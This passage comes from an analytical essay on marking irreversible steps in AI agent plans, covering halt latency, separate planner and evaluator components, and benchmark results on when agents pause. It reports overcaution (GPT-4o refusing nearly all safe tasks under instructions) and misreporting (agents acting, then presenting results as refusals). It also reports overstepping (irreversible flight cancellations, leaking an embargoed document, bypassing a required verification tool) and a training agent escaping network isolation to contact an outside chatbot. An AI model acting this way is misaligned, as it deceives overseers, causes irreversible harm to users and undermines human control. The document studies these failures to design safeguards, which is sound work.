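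The 35 seconds also begins only when somebody decides to stop. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises both OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out the company's current safeguards, and an incident on 20 September 2026. An agent in training found a gap in its isolation from the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The job stopped about two and a half hours after that. A faster halt command would have shortened only the last part of the delay. At 200 emails a second, an agent sends 180,000 emails in 15 minutes, and the firm's whole run would have ended long before the stop.

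In practice, nobody will notice a mistake in the email and order a halt within 15 seconds, so the decision has to come before the run, which is why the firm sends 500 test emails. The firm could also have the mail program send 5,000 more and then wait for the manager to release the rest. With 5,500 emails sent, the firm could still call off the move and could take a day to decide. The point of no return would then be the release of the remaining emails, which somebody has to do deliberately. Stopping at that point would need no lead time because the program would already have stopped.

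### Who writes the marks and who checks them

In Eric Drexler's open agency model, separate components propose, evaluate and execute a plan. The proposing component would write the marks, since it has the reasoning behind each step. The evaluating component would check them before a person approved the plan, and the executing component would not go past a mark without the required evidence.

Separating the components answers part of an obvious objection, that an agent may label its own steps wrongly. A planner that thinks the old system keeps deleted records for 30 days will mark the deletion as reversible, and reading its explanation won't reveal the error. An evaluator could check several things independently:

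- It can recalculate each last moment from the loss the firm will tolerate, the rate and the lead time.
- It can look up each tool in a registry that somebody else has prepared.
- It can try the abort mode on a copy, for example by switching a test website to the new system and back, then comparing the records.
- It can look for stretches such as the four minutes between website and billing, and for checks that could come before the pivot but come after it.

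The recalculation is easy but needs correct inputs. If the planner supplies a sending rate of 200 and the true rate is 400, the evaluator will confirm the wrong answer unless it gets the rate from the mail service. An evaluator built on the same model as the planner may also make the same mistake about deleted records, much as Challenger's paired temperature sensors shared a weakness.

There is some evidence on parts of this arrangement. Sufi's review found that registry labels were least settled at the middle levels. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) offers the closest evidence for a separate evaluator. It argues that a guard model, which decides whether the user has authorised an action, should be separate from the planning agent and see only the user's message. Text that misleads the planner would then be less likely to reach the guard.

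The guard they tested had a wider view, since it received the whole conversation, though not the planner's reasoning or its instructions. It was also one of several checks, so the results don't show how much the separation itself contributed. It judged whether the user had approved an action, not whether the action could be undone.

### Do agents stop without marks?

Marks would add little if agents reliably recognised on their own when to stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and should refuse or ask a question on the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses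 at random can expect at most 25 per cent.

The agents worked in 42 simulated settings with 541 tools. For tasks that involved changing something, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the critical action, and a language model judged whether its final answer amounted to a refusal. Both results had to match the correct behaviour. For tasks that only asked for information, only the language model's judgement counted.

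Of the 17 models tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs (59.5 per cent) and OpenAI's GPT-4o the fewest (33.0 per cent). On average, the models passed 80.6 per cent of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1 per cent of those where they should hold back. Success at one hardly predicted success at the other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0 per cent) than at acting (76.5 per cent). It passed almost as many pairs as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did better at acting and worse at holding back.

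The averages hide several kinds of failure in the tasks where the agent should have held back:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back without saying so | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then presented the result as a refusal | 2.6% |

The last group contains 115 runs. In 98 of them the task involved changing something, and these make up about 4 per cent of all runs with such tasks. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 the share was roughly one in ten. In one task, the user asked to change a flight but gave contradictory conditions for the new booking. Seven models cancelled the existing flight before pointing out the contradiction, by which time the abort mode had expired.

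The agents that silently held back did no damage in these tests, but they could in a longer plan. An agent that stops without telling anyone after switching the website but before switching the billing program leaves the firm in the worst possible position.

In the tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74 per cent of the agents that failed had already received a tool result that showed it, and carried on. Agents also held back no more reliably when the task would change something (58.5 per cent) than when it only asked for a report (61.8 per cent). Apparently, agents do not take more care over a step just because it is irreversible. This is a good reason to mark such steps explicitly, but Liu and colleagues did not give any agents marked plans, so their test cannot show whether marks would help.

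A mark would also not help much if the agent could ignore it. In one run, GPT-5.4 read out a label identifying a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the document's contents. In another, Opus 4.7 could not use a required verification tool and worked around it with a different tool. The executing component would have to block every route past a mark, including tools the planner did not list.

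These rates come from a single run of each task in an artificial setting. Language models wrote the tasks, although three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and each judged at least 94 of them well designed. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, and later ones may do better, though not necessarily. Among those tested, newer Claude and Gemini models held back more reliably than their predecessors, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting and worse at holding back.

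### Training, instructions and enforcement

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian blame this pattern partly on the way developers measure agents. Most tests count completed tasks. An agent that correctly guesses a missing employee number gets full credit, while one that asks may run out of turns and get none. They cite a review of tests for web agents in which declining to act and leaking the user's credit card details both scored zero. They argue that training adds to the problem because the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer confident ones.

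They propose that an agent say what is missing when it pauses. If the user has left out a necessary detail, the agent asks for it. If the agent cannot confirm the current state of a system, it runs one limited check and hands over to a person if that fails. If the next step is a commitment the user has not approved, the agent states exactly what it is about to do and asks for approval. In the customer-records plan, it would ask the manager "Send to the remaining 594,500 customers?" rather than "Continue?", which would not tell her what she was approving.

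Developers can try to train models to behave this way. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its models and plays a crucial role in training them, but Anthropic cautions that a model's behaviour might not always match it. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI similarly says of its research models that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone, meaning a model's own tendency to behave as intended, to prevent harm at that stage. For employees who use its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI requires by default a separate review that judges potentially risky actions and refers them back to the user. This resembles a mark enforced by the executing component, except that the review decides during the run which actions are risky.

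A firm that buys an agent cannot retrain it but can write instructions for it or put a check between the agent and its tools. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared both approaches with having no policy, using 144 simulated scenarios from staff administration and computer operations. The agent should have paused in 120 of them, where something necessary was missing, and gone ahead in the other 24, where the user had supplied it. The check looked for missing details, confirmed the state of the system and used the guard model to decide whether the user had given approval.

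For four of the seven models, the published percentages correspond to these counts. The first number is the dangerous scenarios in which the agent paused or the check blocked it, out of 120, and the second is the safe ones it completed, out of 24:

| Model | No policy | Written instructions | Check before each tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 and 19 | 100 and 1 | 108 and 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74 and 7 | 91 and 2 | 108 and 19 |
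| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 and 11 | 98 and 15 | 109 and 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 and 22 | 76 and 20 | 105 and 18 |

Instructions made all seven models safer, but GPT-4o then refused almost everything, even when the user had plainly agreed. It treated the instruction to seek confirmation as overriding the confirmation it already had. A firm that only added its marks to the agent's instructions could get the same result. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more of the safe tasks with instructions than without, so a firm would have to test how its own model responds to them.

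The check did better than instructions on both measures for most models, though Llama completed fewer safe tasks with it. About a tenth of the dangerous scenarios still did not count as blocked. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute this to runs in which the agent refused on its own and never reached the check, so not all of these scenarios ended in a dangerous action.

The experiment is small. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios and had a language model produce variations, so the 120 dangerous scenarios are not independent. A single safe scenario changes the completion rate by 4 percentage points. The effect on GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance, but the differences between models under the check may well be.

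### Too many marks

Even with the better results, marking every step is a problem. With the check in place, the models failed to complete between 2 and 6 of the 24 safe scenarios, or 8 to 25 per cent. If each mark causes a needless stop at that rate, a firm can expect at most about one per run from a plan with four marks, but between 8 and 25 from a plan with 100. The people who have to answer that many would probably start approving without reading. The true rate for ordinary steps may be lower, because the safe scenarios were close copies of dangerous ones.

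One reply is to require a decision only where an abort mode is about to expire. In the customer-records plan, the agent may make thousands of tool calls while copying, but none removes an abort mode, so the firm doesn't need to approve each one. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's results support checks over general instructions, but their study did not compare a few well-placed checks with many.

They also suggest adjusting how explicit an approval the guard requires. A bank could require the user to name the exact transfer, while a firm booking rooms could accept a casual "go ahead". They call the balance between safety and needless stops "tunable", which is plausible but untested, because the three conditions they compared do not include stricter and looser versions of the same guard.

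Someone also has to set the conditions for every tool. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think that a small team can do this quickly for a fixed set of tools, but that hundreds of different tools would need experts and people with the authority to set policy. Even the firm's four-step plan needs decisions from an engineer, a manager and the head of data.

### When the plan changes

Marks can become outdated partway through a run. Suppose that while the agent is copying records, the marketing department asks it to send the emails before the switch, to give customers some warning. The agent can easily swap the two steps, but the pivot would then come before the engineer has compared the records. If the copy is bad, 600,000 customers will already have heard about a move that cannot go ahead. The manager approved sending the emails in the old order, and the agent should not treat that approval as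 covering the new one.

The firm can deal with this by tying each approval to a particular version of the plan and having the evaluator recalculate the marks after every change. A reasonable compromise is to ask for approval again only if a mark moves or one of its assumptions changes, since asking after every change would bring back the needless stops. Delaying the deletion by a week would not require new approval, provided the firm can keep the old system that long. A seemingly technical change, such as doubling the sending rate to 400 emails a second, would require it because the last moment to order a halt moves from 15 seconds after the first email to 10 seconds before it.

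Zhai and colleagues tested part of this by running their replanning program on organising an event, arranging travel and publishing a report, with 12 to 15 steps each, and varying how many of the tools allowed a clean undo. But the researchers labelled the simulated tools themselves, and their model of the agent's state leaves out elapsed time. The test therefore shows that an agent can replan using correct labels, but does not cover a label that has become wrong or an abort mode that expires while the agent is replanning.

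The second case could easily arise in the email run. If marketing asks for new wording after 2,000 emails and the agent keeps sending while it replans, it will pass the point of no return in five seconds, so it should stop sending before it replans. If a request arrives during the switch from the old system to the new one, the agent should finish the switch before considering it. A marked plan can specify in advance whether the agent should stop or finish at each step.
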